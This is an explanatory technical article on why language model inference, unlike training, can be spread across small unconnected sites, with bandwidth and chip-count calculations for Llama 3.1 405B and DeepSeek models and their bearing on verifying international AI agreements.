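# Request-level parallelism and why AI inference needs no single large cluster

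## Requests, training steps and clusters

Request-level parallelism is the speed that a computing service gains by handling many independent requests at once on separate machines. Web search and large language model services both depend on it. A company can install complete copies of its language model in a dozen cities, with no fast link between them, and each copy will answer its share of the users. The company usually cannot split the model's training among unconnected sites in the same way. To produce a frontier model, developers have normally had to gather thousands of chips on one very fast network and keep them exchanging data for weeks or months.

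Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on finding large groups of fast-linked chips. If training requires such a group, inspectors can learn a good deal about who is training what by looking for one. But they may learn little about how much a country or company uses the models it already has if a service can run those models without such a group.

### Independent requests

The idea of request-level parallelism comes from the design of "warehouse-scale computers", buildings that hold tens of thousands of servers and run a small number of very large internet services. In *Warehouse-Scale Computers to Exploit Request-Level and Data-Level Parallelism*, a chapter of their computer architecture textbook, Hennessy and Patterson (2011) point out that the architect of such a computer, unlike most designers of parallel machines, doesn't have to worry about whether customers' programs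 contain enough parallel work to justify the hardware. Their reason is that millions of people use an interactive service independently. What one user reads rarely depends on what another has just written, so the machines rarely have to synchronize (stop and bring their data into agreement). Shanthi, in *Warehouse-Scale Computers*, course notes that follow the same textbook, describes request-level parallelism as parallelism among "largely decoupled tasks".

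*Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) used the term before the textbook did, and its description of Google's search engine is still the easiest way to understand it. Google ran its search on more than 15,000 ordinary PCs in several clusters around the world, each with a few thousand machines on a shared network. When a user typed a query, the browser first looked up Google's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Google's load balancer answered with the address of one cluster, chosen for its closeness to the user and its spare capacity. That cluster then did all the work for the query. *Warehouse Scale Computing*, a set of lecture slides by Kolb and Weaver for a Berkeley course, describes the method as telling "different people to use a different computer."

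The machines inside the cluster communicated a lot. The index of the web was too big for one machine, so Google split it into shards and sent each query to one machine for every shard. Another machine then merged the partial results into a page. An average query read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles. Request-level parallelism therefore means that the traffic for one request stays within one site and that no traffic has to pass between requests, even if many machines work on each one. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2018) states outright that different search queries have no logical interaction, and it describes distant data centers that serve as complete replicas of the same service.

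The arrangement works because a search query reads the index without changing it. Google updated the index rarely enough that it could direct queries away from one replica, load the new version there and bring the replica back. Services that store what their users write are harder to replicate. One person's email has little to do with another's, so the requests still divide well, but a provider that wants the mail to survive a fire must keep copies in several data centers and send every change to all of them.

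Independence also saved Google money on networking. In late 2002, a rack of ordinary servers with 176 processors cost about $278,000, while a single high-end server with eight processors of the same speed cost about $758,000. Barroso, Dean and Hölzle attributed much of the difference to the high-end machine's greater reliability and much faster internal connections, neither of which search needed.

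### The same weights, or a shared update

A language model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The trained model is a list of numbers called weights, or parameters, and many large models have hundreds of billions of them. To produce an output, a computer calculates the next token from the weights and the input tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. If *w* stands for the weights and *x* for one request's input, the output is a function f(*w*, *x*), apart from the effect of the random numbers that most services use to vary their answers.

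Suppose a company has two replicas, each a complete working copy of the model on one chip or a group of chips. The replica in Oregon computes f(*w*, *x*₁) and the replica in Finland computes f(*w*, *x*₂). Neither computation uses the other's input or result, so the two sites have nothing to exchange. The weights are like the search index in that every request reads them without changing them. When the developer releases a new version, each site can download it once.

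Requests remain largely independent even in long conversations and when providers process them in batches. Each answer in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, but the service can include the earlier text in the new input, so any replica can take the next turn. Providers also run many users' requests together on the same chips to make better use of the hardware. These requests share machine time and weights but do not contribute to one another's answers.

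Training changes the weights, and that is the whole difficulty. In each training step the developer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts that text, and computes a gradient: a list of adjustments, one for every weight, that would improve the predictions. To save time, the developer divides the batch among many replicas. Each replica *r* arrives at its own list of adjustments *g*ᵣ from its own share of the text. With *R* replicas, and with the size of the step already included in *g*, the simplest form of the update is

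*w*(next) = *w* + (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ᵣ + … + *g*_R) / *R*

Every replica needs the left-hand side before it can begin the next step, and the right-hand side contains a term from every other replica.

Without the exchange, the replicas become different models. For example, if a model has a single weight of 1.0, replica A might compute an adjustment of −0.4 from its text and replica B an adjustment of +0.2 from its own. If the replicas combine their results, both apply the average, −0.1, and continue from 0.9. If they do not, A continues from 0.6 and B from 1.2. Each has then learned from only half of the text, and the adjustments that B computes in the next step no longer fit A. After thousands of such steps, the developer has two separately trained models and no obvious way to merge them.

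In standard practice, the replicas therefore stop at the end of every step and perform an all-reduce, an operation that combines all their gradients and gives each replica the result. *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) states that each replica must end up with the sum of the gradients over the entire batch. All the replicas must therefore wait for the slowest one. Looser methods have existed for a long time. Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan mention asynchronous training, in which each replica reports to a central server whenever it is ready, but they add that synchronous training had produced better models in the results then available. Exchanging gradients at every step is thus the usual method, but training doesn't strictly require it. Much of the case for looking at clusters depends on whether developers can get by with far fewer exchanges, which is an empirical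 question.

### Nodes, pods and clusters

The interconnect is the network that carries data between AI chips, and its speed depends heavily on distance. A node is one server with several AI chips, often eight, and the links inside it are usually the fastest the chips have. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to one another and slower links to everything else; it may be a single node or fill several racks. A cluster is a set of many nodes or pods on a shared network fast enough for all of them to work on one job.

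Cost explains much of this layering. Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan gave a rule of thumb in 2018 that a network switch with ten times the capacity often costs about a hundred times as much. Builders therefore connect the servers in one rack at full speed and have them share a much lower-capacity connection to the other racks. In one typical design, 40 servers share eight outgoing links, so each server gets a fifth of its full speed when all of them send data out of the rack at once. Speed drops even more between data centers, enough that programmers tend to treat two sites as two computers. Equipment has become much faster since 2018, but developers still have to decide which part of the work goes over which kind of link.

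### Four ways to divide a model's work

There are four common ways to spread a model's work over many chips, and developers of large models usually combine them. The relevant differences here are what each one sends over the network and how often.

Data parallelism gives every replica the full set of weights and a different part of the batch. In training, the replicas combine their gradients with an all-reduce. *ZipCCL* (2026) places this all-reduce in the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes gradients from the output back to the input. A variant for models that strain the chips' memory splits the weights across the chips as well, so the chips must also collect weights from one another during every step.

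A model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of weights. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer by giving each chip a slice of every table. The chips must keep combining their activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. *The Life of a Token* (2026) counts two of these combining steps, called all-reduces, per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

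Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into stages and puts each stage on its own chip or group of chips. Each stage sends its activations only to the next stage, and in training it receives gradients back. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) lists these transfers and the "bubble", the time that stages spend idle, as the main overheads. Developers reduce the bubble by feeding the batch through in small portions.

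Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing different experts on different chips. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many experts, which are alternative subnetworks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The token's activations have to travel to the chips that hold the selected experts, and the results have to travel back. *Communicate the Change* (2026) counts two rounds of communication per mixture-of-experts layer each time the model processes its input.

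Some of these methods work over much longer distances than others. *The Life of a Token* analyzes a model similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with tensor parallelism over eight chips. One layer takes about 3 milliseconds for the forward pass and 6 milliseconds for the backward pass, and it needs four all-reduces alongside those 9 milliseconds of work. A signal in optical fiber takes nearly 30 milliseconds to travel from New York to London. *SlimPipe* (2025) reports that developers generally keep tensor parallelism within one node, which avoids such delays. Expert parallelism can require less communication. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that it moves no more data than the simplest form of tensor parallelism, even on pessimistic assumptions about where the selected experts are located, and that careful placement of the experts can often reduce the amount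 substantially.

Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism all divide a single copy of the model across chips, in both training and inference. Chips that share a replica must exchange activations for each token they produce, much as Google's index servers had to pass on their partial results for merging. An inference provider therefore cannot scatter single chips around the world at will if its model is too large for one chip. Data parallelism adds whole replicas, which must join an all-reduce at every step in training but have no gradients to combine in inference, where the only new traffic is requests and answers. Data parallelism without a shared update is request-level parallelism. A service thus needs fast links within each replica, but it can add replicas wherever there is power and an internet connection.

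### Why verification looks for large clusters

The shared update seemed to make limits on AI development easier to verify, because it tied frontier training to thousands of chips on one fast network and so, for most of the field's history, to one building or campus. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that such sites are an appealing lever for governance because they are easy to detect and only a few organizations own them. The largest training runs of that time drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and a site on that scale is hard to hide from the electricity company. Inference services don't need such a site. Providers do run many of their replicas in large data centers, where specialized chips and their upkeep cost less per request, so finding a big cluster does not by itself reveal whether it is used for training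 or inference. But under an agreement that counted only large clusters, providers could move their replicas to smaller ones. The link between training and a single site has been loosening as well. Kryś and colleagues note that developers had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, at distances that are not public, and that newer algorithms often cut the need for synchronization between replicas by a factor of as much as 500.

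## Llama 3.1 405B: the data a training step and a request must move

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. Several generations of models have followed it, but it is still useful for quantifying the difference between training and inference because Meta described its training in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers of later models have often disclosed less. For example, a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 16,000 training chips for Llama 3 but gives no number for Qwen3, a newer Chinese model.

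Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined whether a network speed limit could block training but allow inference. Using Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, they calculated that a group of chips must exchange about 1.5 million times as much data with the outside world in training as in inference.

### One training step

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Each replica took up 128 of them: eight chips shared the arithmetic inside each layer, and sixteen such groups formed a pipeline. The cluster therefore held 128 replicas, each working on different text. Scher and Thiergart treat the 128 chips of one replica as a pod and calculate what has to cross its boundary. (Meta's engineers use "pod" for a larger unit, 3,072 chips with full-speed connections to one another.)

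At the start of a training step, each pod receives 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in total. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the pod's share of the batch is about 278 KB.

The chips then run the forward and backward passes through the model's 126 layers. They exchange a great deal of data during both, but all of it stays inside the pod. Then comes the all-reduce, for which the pod has to send out its gradients. At 16 bits each, they amount to

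405 billion gradients × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 810 GB

The pod must also receive 810 GB, because the averaged gradients take up as much space as its own. Scher and Thiergart assume the simplest arrangement, in which a central server collects the gradients from every pod and returns the average. Each chip then updates its part of the weights without further traffic, and the next step can begin.

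The duration of a step follows from Meta's other figures. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The 128 pods together process 16.8 million tokens per step, so the step requires 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million operations, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁹. Meta's chips each managed 400 trillion operations a second, which makes 6.6 × 10¹⁸ a second for the cluster. The step time and the data rate are then

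4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations ÷ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second ≈ 6.2 seconds

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

This is an average over the whole step, so it assumes that the chips can send gradients while they are still computing. It is also a low estimate. Meta's chips exchanged gradients at 32 bits for numerical stability, which makes them twice the size assumed here. Many clusters also use a ring, in which each replica passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbor, instead of a central server. With 128 replicas, a ring moves nearly twice as much data in and out of each replica as a central server would. Scher and Thiergart chose the lower figures to see whether the gap between training and inference would remain.

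Every chip in Meta's cluster had a 400 Gb/s network connection, so a pod of 128 chips had 6,400 GB/s of capacity, and the gradients used an average of 131 GB/s, or about 2% of it. The exchange becomes more of a problem when the links have less bandwidth, even within one company's network. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a study that models the performance of AI hardware, examined a training run on two pods of 3,072 Google chips each and identified the gradient exchange between the pods as the main communication bottleneck.

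### One request

Meta tested inference with requests of 4,096 input tokens and 256 output tokens. At 17 bits per token, 8.7 KB of input (about 3,000 words) enters the site and 544 bytes of output leave it. The chips process the whole input together (prefill), then generate the answer one token at a time (decoding). They exchange activations during both stages, and *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) counts this traffic as one of three components of the total delay, but the traffic stays inside the replica.

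For these tests, Meta ran one copy of the model on 16 H100s, since the weights at 16 bits do not fit into the memory of eight. Scher and Thiergart read a prefill speed of about 5,000 tokens a second from Meta's chart. To compare like with like, they scaled this up to the 128 chips of the training pod:

5,000 tokens per second ÷ 16 chips × 128 chips = 40,000 tokens per second

40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 85 KB per second

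That is roughly ten magazine articles a second. Decoding is slower, at about 1,000 tokens a second on 16 chips, so the outgoing text would need only 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart use the larger figure, 85 KB/s, which assumes the pod only processes input. Dividing 131 GB/s by this figure gives their ratio of 1.5 million.

The ratio is so large because the size of the gradient does not depend on the amount of text. A pod that processes 278 KB of text in a training step must send an adjustment for each of the 405 billion weights, and it would have to send just as many after processing a single sentence. In inference, the chips use all the same weights but do not have to send them anywhere.

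The training run also provides a check on the inference figure that needs no scaling from 16 chips to 128. A pod that reads 278 KB every 6.2 seconds reads 45 KB/s. Training requires about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so the same pod could read perhaps 135 KB/s if it only ran the forward pass. The 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart use lies between these two rates.

### Both jobs on a 100 Mb/s line

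Suppose a pod's only connection to the outside world is a 100 Mb/s internet line, which many households have. It carries 12.5 MB a second. For training, one set of gradients takes

810 GB ÷ 12.5 MB per second = 64,800 seconds = 18 hours

The averaged gradients take another 18 hours to come back. Even if the two transfers overlapped completely, each step would last 18 hours instead of 6.2 seconds, about 10,000 times as long. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 930,000 steps at the full batch size. Those steps would take 67 days at 6.2 seconds each and 1,900 years at 18 hours each.

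Serving users takes little of the same line's capacity. The incoming 85 KB/s is 0.68 Mb/s, or 0.7% of the capacity, and the outgoing text needs less than 0.2%. Users send text rather than token numbers, and Meta reports an average of 3.94 characters per token, so their uncompressed text would need about 1.3%. Ordinary compression would reduce this to below 1%. At 0.68 Mb/s per pod, the line has room for 147 pods, or about 18,800 chips, which is more than Meta used to train the model.

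### Copying the weights to a new site

A new site must download the model's weights before it can answer any requests. At 16 bits, the weights take up 810 GB, the same as the gradients, so the download also takes 18 hours on the 100 Mb/s line. But the site needs to download them only once per version of the model, and it doesn't have to send anything in return. It can continue to serve the old version while the new one downloads. If the developer released a new version every month, the downloads would average 2.5 Mb/s, which is more than the requests use but still a small part of the line's capacity.

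Providers can also shrink the file by storing weights at lower precision, as they often do for inference. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), for instance, simulates Llama 3.1 405B with 4-bit weights, which would cut the file to about 200 GB and the download to four and a half hours. Each site needs to download only one copy, because the replicas there can copy it over the local network. A developer with a very slow connection could mail a hard drive instead. Copying becomes an obstacle only on far slower lines. Scher and Thiergart calculate that it would take 75 days at 1 Mb/s, which they suggest as a speed limit.

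### Bandwidth and latency

The bandwidth of a link is the amount of data it can carry per second. Its latency is the delay before any data arrives at all, which depends mostly on distance. The time for a transfer is roughly

time = latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the latency of optical fiber at 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km. If a user at that distance sends one of Meta's sample requests over the 100 Mb/s line, the input takes 0.7 milliseconds to transmit and 24 milliseconds to travel. The output takes almost no time to transmit and another 24 milliseconds to travel. The long-distance link adds only about 50 milliseconds to the request, because the data crosses it once in each direction and the model generates all 256 tokens on site. Many services display the answer word by word,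 which adds no round trips because they can send each word without waiting for a reply from the user.

Training has to wait for the network link at every synchronization, but with data parallelism the latency is tolerable. A round trip of 48 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 6.2-second step and adds up to about 12 hours over 930,000 steps. The delay would be much worse for a replica split over the same distance, because each of its 126 layers requires two all-reduces. Signal delay alone would take at least six seconds for each token generated. Training over the internet is so slow because of limited bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that even a 10 Gb/s business connection with a latency of 100 milliseconds could transmit, in one second, the gradients of a model with at most 560 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 700 times as many.

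A developer can solve this problem by paying for faster links between sites. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites along 4,800 km of dedicated fiber, built to train a model with 72 trillion weights. Its links would carry 6 million Gb/s and complete each synchronization in about 220 milliseconds, while a training step would take about five seconds. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers. By the same standard, which limits synchronization to 5% of the step time, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 23,000 Gb/s. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers can carry about 51,000 Gb/s, so a single pair would be enough. Training can therefore be spread across several sites despite the 1.5-million ratio, but sites that train together by the standard method need a very different kind of connection from the one that inference needs, and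 inspectors might look for it.

Meta's engineers found that because each training step waits for the slowest replica, a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. The failure of one chip could also force the whole job to restart, and the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. If independent replicas had been answering requests on the same hardware, a fault would have affected only the requests on one replica. When all the chips paused together during training, the data center's power draw could change by tens of megawatts at once.

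### How far the ratio could move

Scher and Thiergart present their calculation as illustrative and list several sources of error. Most are too small to matter against a factor of 1.5 million, but a few are large enough to matter.

They consider the scaling from 16 chips to 128 a major weakness, because each chip in a larger group may process more tokens. But the chips' arithmetic speed limits this error. Meta's 400 trillion operations a second were 41% of an H100's maximum at 16 bits, so that maximum is a little under 1,000 trillion. Processing one input token takes two operations per weight, or 810 billion, so an H100 can process at most about 1,200 input tokens a second at this precision. Each chip in Meta's test processed about 310, so better scaling could at most quadruple the inference traffic. Lower precision could add to that, and Meta measured a gain of up to 50% in prefill from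 using 8-bit numbers in part of the model. Together, these changes should reduce the ratio by less than a factor of ten.

Repeated text could also reduce it by a factor of about ten. A service often receives the same opening many times, for example when a user continues a long conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a system that stores the results for such text on disk and reuses them. If nine-tenths of the input were repeated, the site could take in ten times as much text for the same amount of computation. The provider could avoid most of this traffic by storing the conversations at the site and having users send only what is new.

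Images and video can increase the traffic hundreds or thousands of times. In Meta's experiments, an image consisted of up to four tiles of 336 × 336 pixels and came to 2,308 tokens on average. At three bytes per pixel, four uncompressed tiles take up 1.35 MB, or almost 600 bytes per token, compared with about two for text. A pod that processed images as fast as text would thus need nearly 300 times the bandwidth, and the ratio would fall to between 5,000 and 6,000. Meta's video version merged 32 frames into one before the language model processed them, so uncompressed video could increase the traffic by up to another 32 times. Standard compression avoids much of this increase, but Scher and Thiergart were unsure how to handle image and video services and considered restricting many pods to text.

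The size of the site also matters. A site with many pods can combine their gradients locally and send out a single set, so its training traffic does not grow with the number of pods, but its request traffic does. If Meta had divided its 16,384 chips equally between two sites, each with 64 pods, the ratio for each site would have been about 24,000.

A developer might also split the model between pods as a pipeline and send activations instead of gradients. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token between layers as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits, about 15,000 times as much data as the 17 bits of the token itself. This gap is large but about a hundred times smaller than the gap for gradients, so Scher and Thiergart take pipelining seriously as a way around a speed limit.

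New training methods would narrow the gap most. Scher and Thiergart consider a run in which the pods synchronize a hundred times less often and compress each exchange a hundredfold. The required rate would fall from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s, just above the capacity of the 100 Mb/s line, and the ratio would drop to about 150. They call this adjustment rough, and because they multiplied results from separate experiments, it does not show that a frontier model would train well under both conditions. Only uncompressed video could narrow the gap by a similar factor, and providers can already undo much of that effect with standard compression. Research on how far developers can reduce training traffic is still under way.

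Other errors make the ratio too low. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink text from 17 bits per token to less than one, which would multiply the ratio by more than 17. They also note that other published measurements of Llama's inference speed are lower than Meta's.

### The same comparison for newer models

More recent models are larger, and developers train them on larger batches. The *DeepSeek-V4* report lists 1.6 trillion weights for the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens. It also describes rounding most of the gradients to 16 bits before the exchange, so the assumption of 16-bit gradients, which was too generous for Meta's training run, is now close to actual practice. Comparing bytes per step doesn't require knowing the number of chips or the step time. DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor from late 2024, has 671 billion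 weights, and Epoch AI gives its maximum batch as 63 million tokens.

| Model | One set of gradients at 16 bits | Text of the whole batch at 17 bits per token | Gradients ÷ text | One set of gradients on a 100 Mb/s line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 TB | 36 MB | 23,000 | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.34 TB | 134 MB | 10,000 | 30 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 TB | 201 MB | 16,000 | 71 hours |

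These ratios are lower than 1.5 million because they count the text that all the replicas read. If a developer divides the batch among 128 replicas, each reads 1/128 of the text but still sends a full set of gradients. The ratio per replica is then 2.9 million for Llama, 1.3 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Data rates are harder to compare. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips took 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, a step took about 20 seconds and the gradients required 67 GB/s in each direction, half of Llama's figure. For inference, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured about 10,300 input tokens a second for the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, on four older AMD accelerators with two processor dies each. Scaled to 128 dies, that rate corresponds to about 350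 KB/s, four times Llama's figure.

Dividing 67 GB/s by 350 KB/s gives a ratio of about 190,000. The two rates come from different models and different makes of chip, and newer hardware would serve the model faster, so the ratio for a current model could well be several times lower. One reason for a decline is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, which lets the chips read more text per second, while a training run still has to exchange gradients for all the weights. Another is that larger batches leave more time between exchanges. But a pod serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the measured speed would use less than 3% of the 100 Mb/s line, and sending a single set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gradients would occupy the same line for three days.

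## DeepSeek-V3: how many chips one copy of a large model needs

The chips inside a replica need fast links, so the smallest useful inference site is about as large as one replica. In Meta's tests, one replica of Llama 3.1 405B used 16 chips.

DeepSeek-V3 is better for finding the lower limit because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has published how it divides the model among chips and how much traffic it handles. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, has the same architecture, so figures for one largely apply to the other.

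### What fits in memory

AI chips hold the weights in fast memory next to the processor. At 8 bits each, 671 billion weights take up 671 GB. An H100 or H800 (the H100's variant for the Chinese market) has 80 GB of this memory and the newer H200 has 141 GB, so a node of eight chips offers

8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

A node of H100s falls 31 GB short of holding the weights, while a node of H200s has 457 GB left over. *DeepSeek R1*, a setup guide from the developers of the inference program vLLM, therefore uses one node of eight H200s by default. A provider with 80 GB chips must either use two nodes or store the weights at lower precision.

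Newer chips have lowered the number further. vLLM (2026) reports that the weights fit on two Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. That is 576 GB in total, so the weights must be stored at fewer than 8 bits each; at 4 bits, they take about 336 GB. Microsoft has served DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model of the same size, from single nodes with four Nvidia GB200 chips each.

The model can even run with one consumer graphics card. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a server costing about $10,000 that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second. No consumer card can hold all the weights, so most stay in the server's ordinary memory. The speed is close to what DeepSeek's own customers get, but the server reaches it with only a single user.

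### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

In both prefill (reading the input) and decoding (generating the answer), the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. To do this, every layer computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and uses them again when processing later tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chips can store them in a key-value cache. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes prefill as building this cache and decoding as using it. Without the cache, the chips would have to process the entire text again for every token of the answer.

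The cache takes up memory until the answer is finished. Zhao and colleagues put its size at 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the keys and values. In DeepSeek's service, the cache held an average of 4,989 tokens per request during decoding, or about 350 MB. The 457 GB left over on eight H200s could hold the caches of about 1,300 such requests if the chips stored nothing twice and needed no memory for anything else.

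### Why decoding needs many users

During prefill, thousands of input tokens use each weight that a chip reads from memory. During decoding, a request contributes only one token per step, and the chip has to read the weights again for the next step. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a report from the organization behind another popular inference program, an H800 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its memory delivers about 3.35 TB a second. The chip can therefore perform

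1,979 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 590 operations per byte

Each weight takes up one byte and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A single request thus uses 2 of the 590 operations that the chip could perform while it waits for the next byte. About 295 requests would have to share each weight before arithmetic, and not memory speed, became the limit. This is why providers decode many users' answers in one batch: the chips read the weights once for all of them. (Batching does not help with the caches, because each request has its own.)

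A mixture of experts needs an even larger batch. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so each expert receives 1/32 of the batch on average. The provider would need about 9,400 requests in progress at once to give each expert an average of 295 tokens.

*Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) measured the benefit of batching on one node of eight H200s. Its published results are for versions of DeepSeek-V3 with at most six active experts instead of eight, so they probably overstate the full model's speed somewhat. The costs below use the rental price of $1.22 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives for the largest cloud companies.

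| Requests at once | Tokens per second, whole node | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 479 | $5.66 |
| 8 | 1,041 | $2.60 |
| 64 | 3,755 | $0.72 |
| 512 | 9,379 | $0.29 |
| 768 | 9,453 | $0.29 |

The node costs the same per hour in every row. With 512 requests it produces about twenty times as many tokens as with two, but each request's speed falls from 240 tokens a second to 18. Beyond 512, adding requests mostly slows down the others.

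### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips, which *ASAP* (2026) calls standard practice in production. Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decoding, so the best way to divide the model across chips differs between the two. Separating them also keeps one user's long input from delaying other users' next tokens.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a "minimum deployment unit" of 32 H800s for prefill and 320 for decoding. In the decoding unit, each chip held one expert per layer. The 256 routed experts took 256 chips, and the other 64 held copies of the busiest experts and the shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek's design set this minimum, and the model itself could run on fewer chips, since the 320 chips had 25.6 TB of memory, 38 times the size of the weights.

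By February 2025, DeepSeek had reduced the decoding unit to 144 chips, with two routed experts and the shared expert on each. It published this setup and a day's statistics in an overview of its inference system, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. It used an average of 226.75 nodes (about 1,800 chips) and a peak of 278 (about 2,200 chips). At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the hardware cost $87,072 for the day, or 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

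DeepSeek (2025) also lists the speed of a node, 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens in decoding. These figures make it possible to estimate how many units were at work:

608 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 73,700 tokens per second ≈ 95 nodes for prefill

168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 14,800 tokens per second ≈ 131 nodes for decoding

The sum agrees with the reported average. DeepSeek was running about 24 prefill units of 4 nodes each and 7 decoding units of 18 nodes each. A site with one decoding unit and enough prefill capacity to match would have had about 250 chips. DeepSeek could therefore have divided one of the world's busiest AI services among seven such sites, or nine at the peak, with no fast link between them.

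The batches were very large. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so on average about 93,000 answers must have been in progress at once, or nearly 13,000 per decoding unit. Each expert would then have received about 400 tokens per step. DeepSeek splits each batch into two portions so that the chips can compute on one while exchanging data for the other. By this estimate, 144 chips were enough to bring decoding close to the point where arithmetic and memory speed are in balance.

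### The minimum and the cheapest size

A provider can run DeepSeek-V3 on a single node, but often at a higher cost per token than on several. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), which derives the model's speed from hardware properties, concludes that providers need several nodes to host such models effectively. With several nodes, each chip holds fewer experts, reads fewer weights per step and has more memory left for caches.

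LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) tested this on 96 H100s across twelve nodes. Its reproduction of DeepSeek's system produced up to five times as much output as plain tensor parallelism on the same hardware. Some of that gain came from better software rather than the size of the unit. On H200s, vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second per chip across several nodes, compared with about 1,200 at best in the single-node test above. The software and workloads differed too, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.

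The penalty is much worse when the chips have too little memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that, at 50 tokens a second per user, each H200 produced 982 tokens a second and each H100 only 74. The price per million tokens was $0.34 on H200s and $4.38 on H100s, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200's extra memory and faster access to it probably explain most of the difference, but the tests also used different serving software. The gap shrinks when users accept slower answers. The highest throughput measured in any configuration was 2,965 tokens a second per H200 and 1,376 per H100.

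Newer hardware has made single nodes more attractive. Microsoft found that one node of four GB200s could serve up to 16 times as many users per chip as a node of H200s at the same latency, partly because of 4-bit weights. The $10,000 server, though, is a very expensive way to serve the public. DeepSeek got 1,850 tokens a second from each H800 in its decoding units, and matching one of those chips would take more than 90 of the servers, costing over $900,000.

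### A larger model in 2026

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a deployment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 2.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The deployment uses Nvidia H20 chips, which have plenty of memory but only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. The weights would take up 1.6 TB at 8 bits each, but with most of them stored at 4 bits, they fit on a single node of eight 141 GB chips.

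That single node was the fastest option for one user, at up to 271 tokens a second. But it had only enough memory left for one request with a context (input and answer together) of a million tokens. For high throughput, the smallest decoding unit was 16 chips, and a 32-chip unit was the choice for long contexts. When each chip had 16 or 32 requests, the 16-chip unit produced 3.6% to 20% more tokens per chip, because more of the experts' traffic stayed inside a node. The 32-chip unit had room for four requests of a million tokens each per chip, or 128 in total, while the 16-chip unit had room for two per chip, or 32 in total. LMSYS preferred the larger unit for its own mix of requests.

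Prefill ran on 16 or 32 more chips, depending on the length of the input, so a complete site needed 32 to 64 chips. In the benchmarks, the smallest combination could take in 16,900 tokens a second and produce 9,300. About 200 such sites would have matched DeepSeek's output of February 2025.

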